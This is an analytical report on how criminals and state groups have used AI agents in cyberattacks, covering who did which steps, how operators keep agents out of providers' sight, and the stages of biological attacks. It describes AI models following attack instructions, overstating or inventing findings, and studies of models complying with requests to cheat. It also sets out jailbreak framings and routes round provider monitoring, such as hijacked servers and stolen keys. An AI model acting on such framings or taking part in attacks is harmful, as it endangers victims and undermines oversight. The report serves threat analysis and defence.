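OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold doesn't even give a baseline date. A model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Read literally, this wouldn't count a bottleneck that last year's model had already removed. OpenAI can hardly have meant that, but a baseline date would have ruled out that reading.

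## Who carries out the steps in documented misuse

In the attacks that companies have documented since mid-2025, agents did most of the searching, breaking in and copying. People usually chose the victims, decided when to go further and made money from the results. Experts disagree about how much of the work the agents did, and nearly all the evidence comes from firms that sell AI models or security services.

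### An extortion case, step by step

The six-step extortion example closely resembles a real case. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in attacks that may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal wrote the agent a file of standing instructions with preferred methods, rules for ranking victims and a cover story about authorised security testing.

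Claude had a part in all six steps. It scanned thousands of internet-facing systems to find vulnerable ones, gave live help during break-ins, and found and extracted the data worth stealing. It then read victims' financial records to work out what each could pay, and wrote ransom notes tailored to each victim. Most of the demands were between $75,000 and $500,000.

A criminal has reason to delegate even the decision of how much to demand. It takes judgement, but it also takes hours of reading a victim's accounts, which Claude could do quickly for one victim after another. The evidence is thinnest for the last step, negotiating payment. Claude drafted advice on it, but Anthropic describes no exchange with a victim and doesn't mention whether anyone paid.

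It is also hard to tell who was in charge. In August 2025 Anthropic wrote that Claude had made both tactical and strategic decisions, such as which data to take. In November it wrote that people had remained "very much in the loop" in the activity it reported in August, and that the intrusions had begun with already compromised network access. Both accounts can be true if the criminal set the direction and left many choices to Claude. But someone who read only the August account would probably underestimate what the criminal contributed, especially to getting in.

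### An espionage campaign with approval points

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) gives the most detailed public account of how people and agents divided the work of an attack. It describes a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and attributes to the Chinese state. In September 2025 the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

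The operators built a framework in which Claude broke each attack into small tasks and gave them to other copies of itself. Many of the tasks looked legitimate on their own, and the operators claimed to be doing defensive security work. People chose the targets. Agents then mapped each network, looked for weaknesses and reported back, and a person decided whether to attack. A person also authorised the use of stolen passwords to get further into the network, and made the final decision about what to take.

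The human operator's decisions took little time. In one example, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing and approving the work. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting and sorting the contents of a database, and the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes on review. At most, the two reviews total 30 minutes, so one person could in principle approve attacks on 16 victims in an eight-hour day. Requiring human approval therefore does little to limit the number of attacks if the operator always gives it.

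Checking the agents' work may have limited the campaign more. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, including passwords that didn't work. It also presented public information as important discoveries. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, because the operators had to verify every result. The two examples don't show how long the checking took across the campaign.

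### The cases of 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a Russian-speaking espionage group, GTG-20006, that used AI agents at every stage. The agents researched targets, ran phishing campaigns, executed commands inside victims' systems and organised hundreds of gigabytes of stolen material. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. A person made each targeting decision and revised the automated workflows when needed, but scheduled jobs harvested victims' cloud storage with nobody involved.

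The same report covers break-ins by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for data extortion. One suspected affiliate breached a software provider and used that access to extract data belonging to about 200 of the provider's customers. Agents did nearly all of the work. In another break-in, the attacker went from a single stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. People were more involved in the extortion. After taking more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, the operators posted it on a public website to pressure the victim to pay.

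Google's evidence comes partly from Mandiant, its incident-response business, which investigates attacks from the victim's side. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* summarises the findings Google published in September 2026. In one case, an attacker who had compromised an organisation's cloud systems used a coding chatbot and a set of agent instructions to plan, build and run a mass theft of login credentials. The theft took less than six hours and yielded thousands of third parties' credentials. The agents scanned for weaknesses and fixed problems as they arose, without further instructions.

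On 16 November Google reported that its analysts had found a framework named exploit_agent on an exposed server. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), the framework examines security updates to popular web applications, infers which flaw each update fixed, and writes and runs an attack on that flaw, all without human involvement.

| Case | Reported by | What people did | What agents did | What remains unclear |
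|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data extortion, August 2025 | Anthropic | Wrote the standing instructions and directed the operation | Scanned for targets, helped with break-ins, took and sorted data, calculated demands, wrote ransom notes | Who negotiated, and whether anyone paid |
| GTG-1002, November 2025 | Anthropic | Built the framework, chose targets, approved attacks and thefts, checked results | Mapped networks, found and exploited flaws, moved through networks, extracted and sorted data | How Anthropic calculated the agents' share |
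| GTG-20006, September 2026 | Anthropic | Made each targeting decision and refined the workflows | Ran phishing, executed commands, rebuilt malware, copied and organised data | How much of the theft ran unattended |
| ShinyHunters-linked breaches, September 2026 | Anthropic | Set general goals and pressed victims to pay | Explored systems, wrote and ran scripts, extracted data | How the split varied between affiliates |
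| Credential theft, September 2026 | Google, as described by Help Net Security | Supplied a prompt and agent instructions | Planned and built the campaign, scanned, fixed problems, harvested credentials | How the attacker first got into the cloud systems |
| exploit_agent, November 2026 | Google, as described by Help Net Security | Set up the framework and probably chose the kind of target | Found patched flaws, wrote exploits and ran them | Whether these exploits produced the stolen data on the server |

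People still do the most at the start and end of an attack. That may be partly because choosing a victim depends on what the operator wants, whereas an agent can often tell whether it has opened a file or logged in to a machine. The start and end are also harder for AI companies to observe, because people can discuss whom to attack or collect a victim's payment without using an AI model.

### How much of GTG-1002 was autonomous?

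Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work in the GTG-1002 campaign. Several academics thought this was too high. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Seun Ajao, who teaches data science and AI at Manchester Metropolitan University, called much of the account plausible but probably overstated. He pointed out that state-backed groups had automated their work for years. He found some details convincing, including the need to correct Claude's invented findings and the small number of successful break-ins.

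Katerina Mitrokotsa, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of St. Gallen, found the 90% figure hard to accept, according to Antena 3's *Hackeri chinezi și un atac „automatizat” cu ajutorul chatbot-ului AI Claude*. In her view, Claude coordinated the work under human supervision, people oversaw every critical decision, and the result was closer to advanced automation than to real autonomy.

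Her description is close to the one in Anthropic's full report, which also describes people approving each escalation. The disagreement is mostly about what to count. Anthropic based its estimate on the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity. By such measures, an agent that makes several requests a second will account for far more of the operation than a person who makes four decisions a day, even if the attack could not proceed without those decisions. Counting decisions instead would give people a much larger share.

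The figure probably also leaves out work that Anthropic could not see, especially building the framework. If, to use invented numbers, agents worked for 900 hours during a campaign and people supervised them for 100, the agents did 90% of the work. If the same people had first spent 400 hours building the framework, the agents' share of the whole project was 64%. Anthropic does not give the totals needed for either calculation. For a second campaign with the same framework, though, 90% would be the more useful figure, because the operators would already have built it.

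Mike Wilkes, an adjunct professor at Columbia and New York University, thought critics who dismissed the campaign for its basic attacks had missed the importance of an AI system coordinating them, though he agreed that the individual attacks were "trivial". His point seems right for a threat model, because a few people ran attacks on many organisations at once while spending minutes on steps that took Claude hours. That is true whether the agents' share of the work was 60% or 90%. The 80–90% figure is too loosely defined to rely on heavily or to compare with a percentage from another company's report.

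### Google's reports, from February to November

Over 2026, Google's accounts of misuse shifted from AI helping with separate tasks towards agents handling several stages. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in February, described attackers becoming more productive at researching targets, deceiving people and writing malware. In May the group reported the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to develop a working zero-day exploit, an attack on a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reported that the criminals planned to use it on a large scale, but that their own errors probably hindered them.

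Google's September and November reports seem to conflict. In September Google had "not yet observed threat actors deploying fully autonomous pipelines against targets in the wild". In November it announced that attackers had for the first time automated the discovery and exploitation of flaws with no human in the loop. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* made that claim in its headline.

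Part of the difference is the kind of flaw. CyberInsider describes the September finding more narrowly, as the absence of systems that discover zero-day flaws and exploit them from start to finish against real targets. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* explains that the November framework works from flaws the software's maker has already fixed, so it can only succeed against people who haven't installed the update. Exploiting a fixed flaw is much easier than discovering a new one, since the update indicates where to look.

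The two reports also cover different stages of the attack. A fully autonomous pipeline would presumably run from choosing a victim to getting something of value. The part of exploit_agent that Google calls autonomous finds a flaw, writes an exploit and uses it, which in data extortion is most of step two. The server also held stolen data and scripts for later stages, but Google has not established that the framework's exploits led to the thefts, and it does not say how many victims there were. A comment in one configuration file described the project as a pilot.

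So September's finding can still hold for complete attacks, because November's new evidence concerns the middle of the chain. Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks* notes that Google's November report distinguished the observed activity from attacks that are autonomous at every stage. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* adds that Google expects sophisticated attacks of that kind within three to six months, which implies that the era in Google's headline had not quite begun.

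Other firms use the same terms differently. Dream, an Israeli security company, described a July 2026 attack on Taiwanese government systems as "near-autonomous". According to ExecutiveBiz's *Agentic AI & Quantum Computing*, suspected Chinese operatives used freely available agents in 12 waves over four days, compromised 85 government accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. The attack came two months before Google reported that it had seen no fully autonomous pipelines. Both firms could be right, because a "near-autonomous" attack can still involve a person who picks the target and reads the results. A list of the steps people carried out would be more informative than either label.

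### The 832 banned accounts

Case studies can't show how common any of this is. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account had done and matched the activity to the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue of attacker behaviour.

Most of these people used Claude to prepare for attacks. They used it to write malware in 560 cases (67.3%), but to move through a victim's network in only 54 (6.5%). The second figure is low even though 80% of the users in the study misused Claude Code, which is an agent. Many of them apparently used an agent to make something they would then deploy themselves. An attacker's access to an agent therefore doesn't establish that the agent carried out the attack.

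Writing malware and other preparation became less common in the second half of the year, while looking up accounts inside a network and automatically copying data out became more common. Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user posed, what the model contributed and the actual or possible impact. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from about 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that some of the rise may be due to Anthropic getting better at detecting dangerous users.

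The 54 accounts that used Claude to move through networks had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. This technique distinguished high-risk users better than any other. That is partly because of how the scoring works, since using a model inside a victim's network tends to raise the scores for both the model's contribution and the impact. Moving through networks is still a sensible warning sign, because it separates people who are attacking someone from people who are only preparing to.

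### What sophistication still reveals about an operator

Security analysts have traditionally inferred who was behind an attack partly from how difficult it looked. Custom tools, many techniques and several victims at once suggested a well-funded group. The account data weaken that inference. When Guru and colleagues removed technical skill from the risk score, skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the remaining score, accounting for about 8% of its variation. The number of techniques had a similarly weak correlation of 0.27.

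GTG-1002 is the clearest example. It received the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques. The median was 16 techniques, and several low-risk users had more than 30. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference in scores to the scaffold, which let the group link the stages of an attack and run them with little supervision.

Weak operators don't have to match a state's abilities to make sophistication a poor clue. Suppose there are 10 state-backed groups, of which nine can run a complicated campaign against many victims, and 1,000 lone criminals, of which only one can. Nine out of ten such campaigns then come from states, if each capable operator runs one. If free agent software lets 50 of the criminals do the same, the states' share falls to about 15%, although 95% of the criminals still can't manage it. (These numbers are invented too.)

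There is some evidence that people with little skill can use AI agents to break into systems. Mynavi News' *AIエージェントを攻撃に使う4つの脅威アクターの実態とは。クラウドストライクが解明* (2026) reports on four operators whom the security firm CrowdStrike studied after they left their attack frameworks publicly accessible online. The least skilled had only basic security knowledge, but gave 819 ready-made sets of instructions from public repositories to Claude Code and got into government and private systems. Another broke into at least 15 medical institutions in Argentina, using one agent to supervise and another to execute.

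CrowdStrike has only moderate confidence that agents are turning basic break-ins into a commodity, which seems about right given four cases. The FBI made a stronger claim in November. It warned that ARTEX, a free agent framework built for security testing, lets people with minimal expertise run complex operations against several targets at once, but it did not say how many of these operations succeed. ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) reproduces the FBI's statement.

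Other apparent novices are less clear-cut. Anthropic identified two members of a Chinese-speaking espionage group as undergraduates, but they were studying computing, and one had been an intern at a security company. Anthropic also presents a lone French-speaking hacktivist as proof that AI closes the gap in ability. This person got into at least 14 of 42 tracked targets, mostly connected with European politics, and built a searchable database of personal records. That is a lot for one person to do, so the case is good evidence that Claude saved labour. It is weaker evidence that Claude made up for a lack of skill, because Anthropic doesn't establish what the same person could have done without it.

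Threat modellers can still ask who the attacker is, but the skill level they record at the start, from novice to professional, now determines less of what the attacker can do. Two operators with identical training can differ enormously in capability if one has a working scaffold and the other has a chat window. It would help to also record which scaffold an operator has, how many victims one person can oversee, and whether the operator could recognise a false report of success.

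### What each company can see

A model developer sees the requests that reach its own models. Anthropic can often tell that an agent ran a command, but it can't see what another company's model did, a phone call, or most of what happens after a theft. This limit matters more as attackers combine models. The exploit_agent framework was connected to several commercial models and others that ran locally, so no single developer could have observed everything it did.

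Investigators who work for a victim, by contrast, can see what happened inside the network but usually have to infer whether a person or an agent typed the commands. A server that the operator left exposed can help them tell, because it may hold the operator's instructions. Finding one depends on the operator being careless, so this method probably catches fewer of the most skilled attackers.

Developers, incident responders and analysts of exposed servers broadly agree that agents carry out the technical steps in the middle of an attack, and their agreement is a good reason to believe it. They also agree that the attacks are mostly familiar. Anthropic found no operation that relied on an entirely new technique, and Google likewise points to stolen passwords and unpatched systems. Google adds that the agent frameworks "trade stealth for velocity" and leave recognisable traces, which matters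 more to spies than to extortionists.

This evidence does not show how much ordinary cybercrime has changed, and Anthropic's cases were not meant to be typical. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* quotes John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, as saying "we can assume" that all attackers now use AI and benefit from it. His claim is an informed assumption, not a measurement, and it covers criminals who use a chatbot to tidy up an email as well as groups like GTG-1002.

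According to broader Google figures reported by Help Net Security, published flaws and exploits nearly doubled between January and August 2026, and zero-day exploits reached 22 in August, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. But defenders also use AI to look for flaws, and the number of exploits doesn't measure the number of victims. Many of the new exploits don't work. After the makers of PHP, a widely used programming language, fixed two flaws on 21 October, people posted hundreds of supposed exploits online that looked like sophisticated attacks but did nothing. The only harm was the time security staff had to spend checking each one.

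## Fewer accomplices and less exposure for the operator

An operator whose AI agent can do a team's work needs fewer accomplices. Anthropic reports that a hacktivist, several criminals and a state spy each kept up campaigns against multiple victims that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. Using an agent saves labour and also reduces the risk of exposure, because those people would have known about the crime, and any of them could have refused to help, quarrelled over money or gone to the police.

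### Why accomplices restrain crime

A criminal who needs help has to find people with the right skills, pay them and trust them. Anyone the criminal approaches can refuse, and by then they know something about the plan. If half of those approached refuse, recruiting five accomplices means telling about ten people.

The Gunpowder Plot of 1605 failed because an anonymous letter warned Lord Monteagle to stay away from Parliament, and he took it to the government. Searchers then found Guy Fawkes with the gunpowder. Historians have long suspected that Francis Tresham, Monteagle's brother-in-law and one of the last men to join the plot, sent the letter. Accomplices have also exposed criminal hacking groups. Hector Monsegur, a leading member of LulzSec, began working for the FBI after agents caught him in 2011, and helped them build cases against his associates. In August 2021, an affiliate of the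 ransomware group Conti published its attack manuals online after complaining about his pay.

Research on group crime only partly supports the argument. The Australian Institute of Criminology (2020) cites estimates that up to 35% of crimes involve more than one offender. Most crimes therefore already happen without accomplices, so removing the need for them matters mainly for crimes that one person could not otherwise manage. *Co-offending and police notification*, which uses a US survey of crime victims, found that crimes by groups were more likely to reach the police. *Likelihood of Arrest for Robberies, Assaults, and Sexual Offenses* found that arrest was more likely when a group committed a robbery, but less likely when a group committed an assault or a sexual offence. The larger the group, the less likely the police were to arrest everyone in it.

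These studies mostly concern crimes in which the victim meets the offenders, and neither result isolates the effect of informers. They are weak evidence about extortion over the internet.

Accomplices can also encourage crime. The Australian Institute of Criminology notes that offending with others may lead to escalation. *The Consequences of Crime in Company* (2021) starts from the hypothesis that groups commit more severe crimes partly because each member feels less responsible. Someone working alone with an agent has no partner to encourage an attack or talk them out of it.

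### Five accomplices, or one and an agent

In a hypothetical data-extortion plot that needs five accomplices, each has an independent 10% chance of exposing it by informing, boasting or getting caught. The chance of exposure is therefore 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If an AI agent replaces four of the accomplices, the chance falls to 10%.

The agent may run on a service whose provider looks for misuse, though. If the provider has a 30% chance of detecting the plot, the chance that the provider misses it and the remaining accomplice keeps quiet is 0.7 × 0.9, or 63%. Exposure then rises to 37%, and the operator has gained very little. At a detection rate of about 34%, the agent is as risky as the four people it replaced.

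The break-even rate depends heavily on how reliable the accomplices were:

| Chance that each accomplice exposes the plot | Exposure with five accomplices | With one accomplice and an unmonitored agent | With one accomplice and 30% detection | Break-even detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 2% | 31% | 8% |
| 10% | 41% | 10% | 37% | 34% |
| 20% | 67% | 20% | 44% | 59% |

Moving to a monitored agent triples the risk for a gang of trusted friends (first row) but reduces it by about a third for someone who can only recruit unreliable strangers.

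No one knows how often criminal plots leak. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, the best-known attempt to estimate how secrets leak, Grimes (2016) concluded that conspiracies of 1,000 people or more quickly become untenable. Popular Science's *How Many Co-Conspirators Can You Have Before Your Secret Leaks?* explains that he worked from three real secrets, including the Tuskegee syphilis experiment, which lasted about 25 years. His best case was a 1 in 250,000 chance of a leak per conspirator for each unit of time. At that rate, five accomplices would hardly matter. But the figure assumes that everyone tries to keep the secret and that no outsider can uncover it. Police look for extortionists, who can often get a shorter sentence by testifying.

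The example also treats detection by a provider as equivalent to betrayal by an accomplice, which overstates the risk that detection poses to the operator. An accomplice may know the operator's name and face, while a provider may have only an email address and an account it can ban. If only a third of detections lead to the operator, the 30% chance of detection becomes a 10% chance of identification, and total exposure is 19%, less than half the risk of working with five people.

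### Distance from the victim

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Brundage, Avin and colleagues anticipated part of this argument before chatbots were widely used. They expected AI to make some people more willing to attack by increasing anonymity and psychological distance. An assassin who uses an autonomous weapon instead of a handgun doesn't have to be at the scene or look at the victim. In one of their fictional scenarios, a cleaning robot carrying a bomb kills a finance minister. Investigators trace the robot to a shop in Potsdam, but the buyer paid cash and they have no further leads.

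Their evidence on psychological distance is indirect. They point out that military drone operators frequently develop post-traumatic stress despite working far from their targets, and infer that removing the remaining contact could have a large effect. This is plausible for violence, but it is less clear how much distance is left to add in computer crime, where an extortionist may never have seen a victim anyway. If the stolen files were medical records, an agent that read them and wrote the threats would still spare the extortionist from learning whose they were.

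### A laboratory test of delegated cheating

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested whether people cheat more when a machine does it for them. In their first study, 597 people in the United States watched ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point they reported. An honest report paid 35 cents, and claiming ten sixes paid 60.

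Some participants reported the rolls themselves. The others had a simple program do it, and the way they instructed the program made a large difference:

| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported them personally | 95% |
| Told the program what to report for each number | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

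A second study, of 801 people, made delegation optional. About half delegated, and their results were very similar to those in the first study. Köbis and colleagues argue that people feel moral discomfort about being dishonest, which they can partly avoid if they don't have to spell out the lie.

The 15% figure probably exaggerates the effect. The dial had seven settings, and only the one at the accuracy end counted as honest, so if everyone had chosen at random, about 14% would have counted as honest. But the main findings held when the researchers analyzed the size of the reported rolls instead of these categories, so the scoring alone is unlikely to explain the effect.

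In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for human agents and for AI models. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no clear evidence that people asked machines to cheat more often than they asked humans. But the machines were much more likely to comply. When the instructions called for full cheating, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time, and Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time. Many of the 975 human agents refused, even though refusing cost them money.

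The fourth study replaced the dice task with a tax-evasion task. Participants earned money by sorting and then declared their income, and 35% of what they declared went to the Red Cross. This time people did request slightly more cheating from machines, telling them to declare 83% of income on average, compared with 85% for human agents. Across the two tasks, human agents carried out roughly 25–40% of requests for full cheating, while the models carried out roughly 60–95%.

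It is unclear how much of this carries over to serious crime. Participants could gain at most 25 cents by lying about the dice, and none risked prison. Someone who has decided to extort a hospital has already accepted doing something far worse, and being able to give vaguer instructions may make no difference to them. The effect seems more likely to matter for undecided people, such as an employee with a stolen password who tells an agent to "see what it can find" and never asks it to steal anything.

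The models' obedience is also a poor guide to how they would respond to a request for an attack. They dated from 2023 and 2024, and developers put far more effort into training models to refuse crimes than to report dice correctly. When the researchers added an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions, compliance fell sharply, though usually not to zero. The human results still help explain why relying on accomplices restrains an operator, since a substantial share of people refused to cheat for someone else even over trivial sums. An agent refuses only because of its training or some other safeguard, and an operator can try to get around either.

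Other experiments on delegation have had mixed results, and the effect evidently depends on the task. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports more cooperation in a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. It also cites earlier work in which people cheated about three times as much when they dealt with a machine instead of a person.

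### Keeping the agent out of the provider's sight

Köbis and colleagues write that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person. An operator who opens an account with an AI company gives the company payment details and a written record of every instruction. Criminals have found several ways to avoid leaving this evidence.

Some operators steal access to AI systems, and others buy it. Anthropic describes a suspected affiliate of the ShinyHunters extortion collective who took a victim's API key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Infobae's *Ciberdelincuentes crearon un agente de IA que secuestra servidores para atacar* (2026) reports that the security firm Pillar Security found an underground market that resold stolen access to more than 30 AI providers at a steep discount and accepted cryptocurrency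 and PayPal. A customer who paid by PayPal would have left a record with the payments company rather than with the AI company.

Another method is to hijack a model on someone else's server. Many organisations run open models with free software such as Ollama, which requires no password by default. According to Infobae, the security firm SentinelLabs and the internet-scanning company Censys counted 175,000 publicly reachable Ollama servers in 130 countries, about half of which could take automated actions as well as produce text.

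Attackers have already used such servers to run hacking agents. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* (2026) describes three operators who connected their tools to the security company's decoy servers between March and May. One sent 140,000 characters of instructions for an attack on a live French auction site and told the agent not to ask permission or reveal the tool's name in any log. On 12 June, Sysdig (2026), another security company, observed an attacker using a hijacked model to direct an automated hacking tool.

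Running an open model on one's own hardware is the most private option, because neither a provider nor a stranger can read the instructions. In the invented example, the chance of exposure then falls to 10%, all of it from the remaining accomplice. However, Help Net Security quotes Google's threat analysts as calling the cost of premium models and powerful computers one of the main barriers for attackers. An operator who rents the computers instead has a provider again, though that provider may not look at what the model is doing. And if a weaker model can't manage a step, the operator may need another human accomplice, who adds another 10% chance of exposure.

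### Symantec's decoy

In October 2026 the security company Symantec reported that it had captured the full instructions for an agent that hijacks AI models to plan its attacks. According to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026), Symantec had set up a *honeypot*, a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. The agent's operators mistook it for a real model and sent it the instructions.

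The operators instructed the model to find targets, exploit common web software, steal databases and passwords, and install programs that mine cryptocurrency. The model had about 74 tools and, in what the operators called "Skynet" mode, could take up to 100,000 steps without human approval. To prevent refusals, the operators described reading password files as ordinary software development. They also told the model to play a fictional companion devoted to them, for whom refusing would be a betrayal.

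Symantec concluded that attackers who hijack a model shift the cost to its owner, stay anonymous and avoid account bans. It also argued that the agent lowers the skill needed to run a broad campaign, because the operator can give it a goal and let it work.

The evidence is clearer about what the operators intended than what they achieved. The decoy never ran the agent's tools (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026), so no one saw the model take any of the 100,000 steps. Symantec recorded more than 127,000 outside requests to the decoy, but most came from people or programs searching for open models and trying stolen keys. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* adds that Symantec did not say how many attackers were involved or how many victims they compromised.

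The operators avoided an AI company's logs, but in doing so they sent their whole plan to a stranger. This risk is difficult to remove because a hijacked model has to receive instructions to follow them. If one open server in a hundred were a decoy, an operator who used fifty at random would have about a 39% chance of reaching at least one. Still, the decoy gave Symantec only a plan and some internet addresses, much less than someone who informs on a partner can usually tell the police. Symantec did not name anyone, and a day later a request to install mining software arrived from a different address.

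### How operators give themselves away

Providers have already used logs to expose many operators who used ordinary accounts. Anthropic (2026) found the 832 accounts in its study of malicious cyber activity through automated safeguards and investigations. In some of the larger cases, it also passed intelligence to the authorities. However, we can't work out the detection rate in the invented example from Anthropic's published cases, because nobody can count the operators it missed.

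Identity checks make it harder to open an account under a false name. They do little to stop someone from using a stolen key, because the provider has already checked the key's owner. The owner may discover the theft from an unexpected bill, but the bill won't show who stole the key.

Agents also behave in recognisable ways. *Hunting for AI Hackers* describes a network of decoy servers that look for signs of a language model in the timing of an attacker's responses and in whether the attacker obeys instructions hidden in the text the server returns. A person would normally ignore such instructions. These tests can show that an attacker is using an agent, which helps a defender decide how to respond, but they don't identify who started the agent.

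Carelessness is often more revealing. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate, known as frkoo, exposed his own server's address and several access tokens for his Telegram bots. Google's analysts also found an openly accessible server that held an agent's instruction files and later managed more than 23,800 stolen passwords, keys and other secrets. Agents may make such mistakes more common by letting people set up systems they don't understand, though a careful operator could ask an agent to check for them.

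### Hired criminal services

Before AI agents existed, criminals could already manage without many accomplices by buying access to a network from one seller, leasing ransomware from another and paying a third to launder the money. These suppliers often know a customer only by a nickname. Even the automated attack that Brundage and colleagues imagined in 2018 relied on such a market. An AI system worked out how to fool an employee, a freelancer wrote the malicious code, and the stolen password was left for someone else to buy.

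Five accomplices may therefore be the wrong comparison. Suppose that, before agents, the same operator would have used two accomplices, each with a 10% chance of exposing the plot, and three hired services, each with a 3% chance. The risk of exposure is then 26%, rather than the 41% with five accomplices. Replacing everyone but one accomplice with an agent reduces that risk only if the provider's detection rate is below about 18%. At 30%, the operator would be safer with the two accomplices and three hired services.

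Hired services cost money, can cheat their customers, and keep records. When Britain's National Crime Agency and its partners seized the systems of the ransomware group LockBit in February 2024, they obtained information about the affiliates who had used its software. An agent running on the operator's own computer has no other customers and no outside provider whom the police could arrest.

ZeroFox's *JADEPUFFER and the Arrival of Agentic Ransomware Threats* (2026) predicts that within six to 12 months, agents will reshape the work of ransomware affiliates, the people who carry out attacks with leased software. ZeroFox, which sells threat intelligence, had seen a growing trade in stolen AI credentials but no packaged attack agents for sale. It judged that agents' malicious code was unreliable and likely to produce extortion demands that didn't work. If sellers start offering ready-made agents,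 operators will again depend on a supplier who might cheat them or keep records, although one supplier may replace several.

Agents seem least able to replace the people who handle the proceeds. An extortionist still has to turn cryptocurrency into money they can spend, which can require someone with a bank account or a business willing not to ask where the money came from. That remaining accomplice may be the easiest for police to trace.

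### Does conspiracy law need a second person?

Conspiracy generally requires more than one person. The main US federal conspiracy statute applies when "two or more persons" agree to commit an offence and at least one of them acts on the agreement. In England and Wales, the Criminal Law Act 1977 requires an agreement with "any other person or persons". An AI agent is not a legal person, so instructing one is not a conspiracy under either law.

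US federal courts have held that a person cannot conspire with an undercover officer alone, because the officer never intends to commit the crime. Some US states allow a conviction in that situation, because only the defendant has to intend the crime. Even in those states, the defendant must have agreed with another human being.

The gap matters most before an attack begins. Conspiracy law lets prosecutors act against a group that has agreed on a crime but done little about it. A person working alone usually has to go further before they can be prosecuted, by taking a "substantial step" under US federal law or doing something "more than merely preparatory" in England and Wales. Giving an agent a named target and starting it might well meet both tests, because the attack could then proceed without the operator, but asking it to research possible victims probably would not.

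An operator whose agent breaks into a computer has committed a crime, with or without a human partner. If there was no partner, prosecutors lose an accomplice who might have testified in return for a lighter sentence. But if the agent ran on a monitored service, they may have the operator's written instructions instead.

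## Biological and chemical attacks, where some steps stay physical

An AI agent can break into a company's network while its operator sits at a desk, but it cannot do the laboratory work that makes up much of a biological or chemical attack. Developers therefore continued to treat AI in this field mainly as a source of information, even after they had begun to worry about agents in computer crime. ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI launched in July 2025, could browse, run code and fill in forms, but OpenAI still expected anyone misusing it for biology to do so mainly by asking it questions persistently over weeks or months.

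Information also matters more for biological weapons than for nuclear ones, according to Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI. He argued that materials are less of a barrier in biology, so security depends more on "scarcity of knowledge and lab skills" (quoted in Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid dangerous bioweapon development*). A model can supply some of the knowledge, but it is much less clear whether it can replace the skills.

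### The five stages

OpenAI divides the creation of a biological threat into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Roughly, these mean planning, obtaining materials, producing enough of them, preparing them for use and spreading them. Each stage mixes work on a computer with work by hand, in very different proportions:

| Stage | Digital work | Physical work |
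|---|---|---|
| Ideation | Reading research, comparing options, planning | Almost none |
| Acquisition | Finding suppliers, writing orders and applications, design | Receiving, storing and preparing materials |
| Magnification | Planning experiments, interpreting results | Making the material and keeping it uncontaminated |
| Formulation | Reading research, analysing test data | Processing and testing |
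| Release | Planning | Nearly everything else |

When the hard steps are physical, advice can matter more than execution. Suppose, using invented figures, that an attack needs two digital steps, each of which a novice gets right half the time, and three laboratory steps, each of which the novice gets right 10% of the time. The whole attempt succeeds about once in 4,000 tries. An agent that does all the digital work perfectly improves the odds to one in 1,000. A chatbot that does none of the digital work, but coaches the novice well enough to double the chance of success at each laboratory step, improves them to one in 500.

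An agent also adds fewer attempts here than in data extortion, because each attempt would still take a person a long time in the lab. But a single success could be catastrophic, so an analyst can't ignore a fourfold increase just because the odds remain low.

OpenAI looked for the "critical steps" in its own, more detailed version of the pathway. It counts a step as critical if an attacker has to complete it, several types of attacker face it, and AI could play a central part in completing it. These criteria are sensible for deciding where safeguards should go, but they are a poor guide to how hard an attack is, because they exclude any step AI can't help with, even one that nearly everyone fails.

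### Why OpenAI classified ChatGPT agent as High

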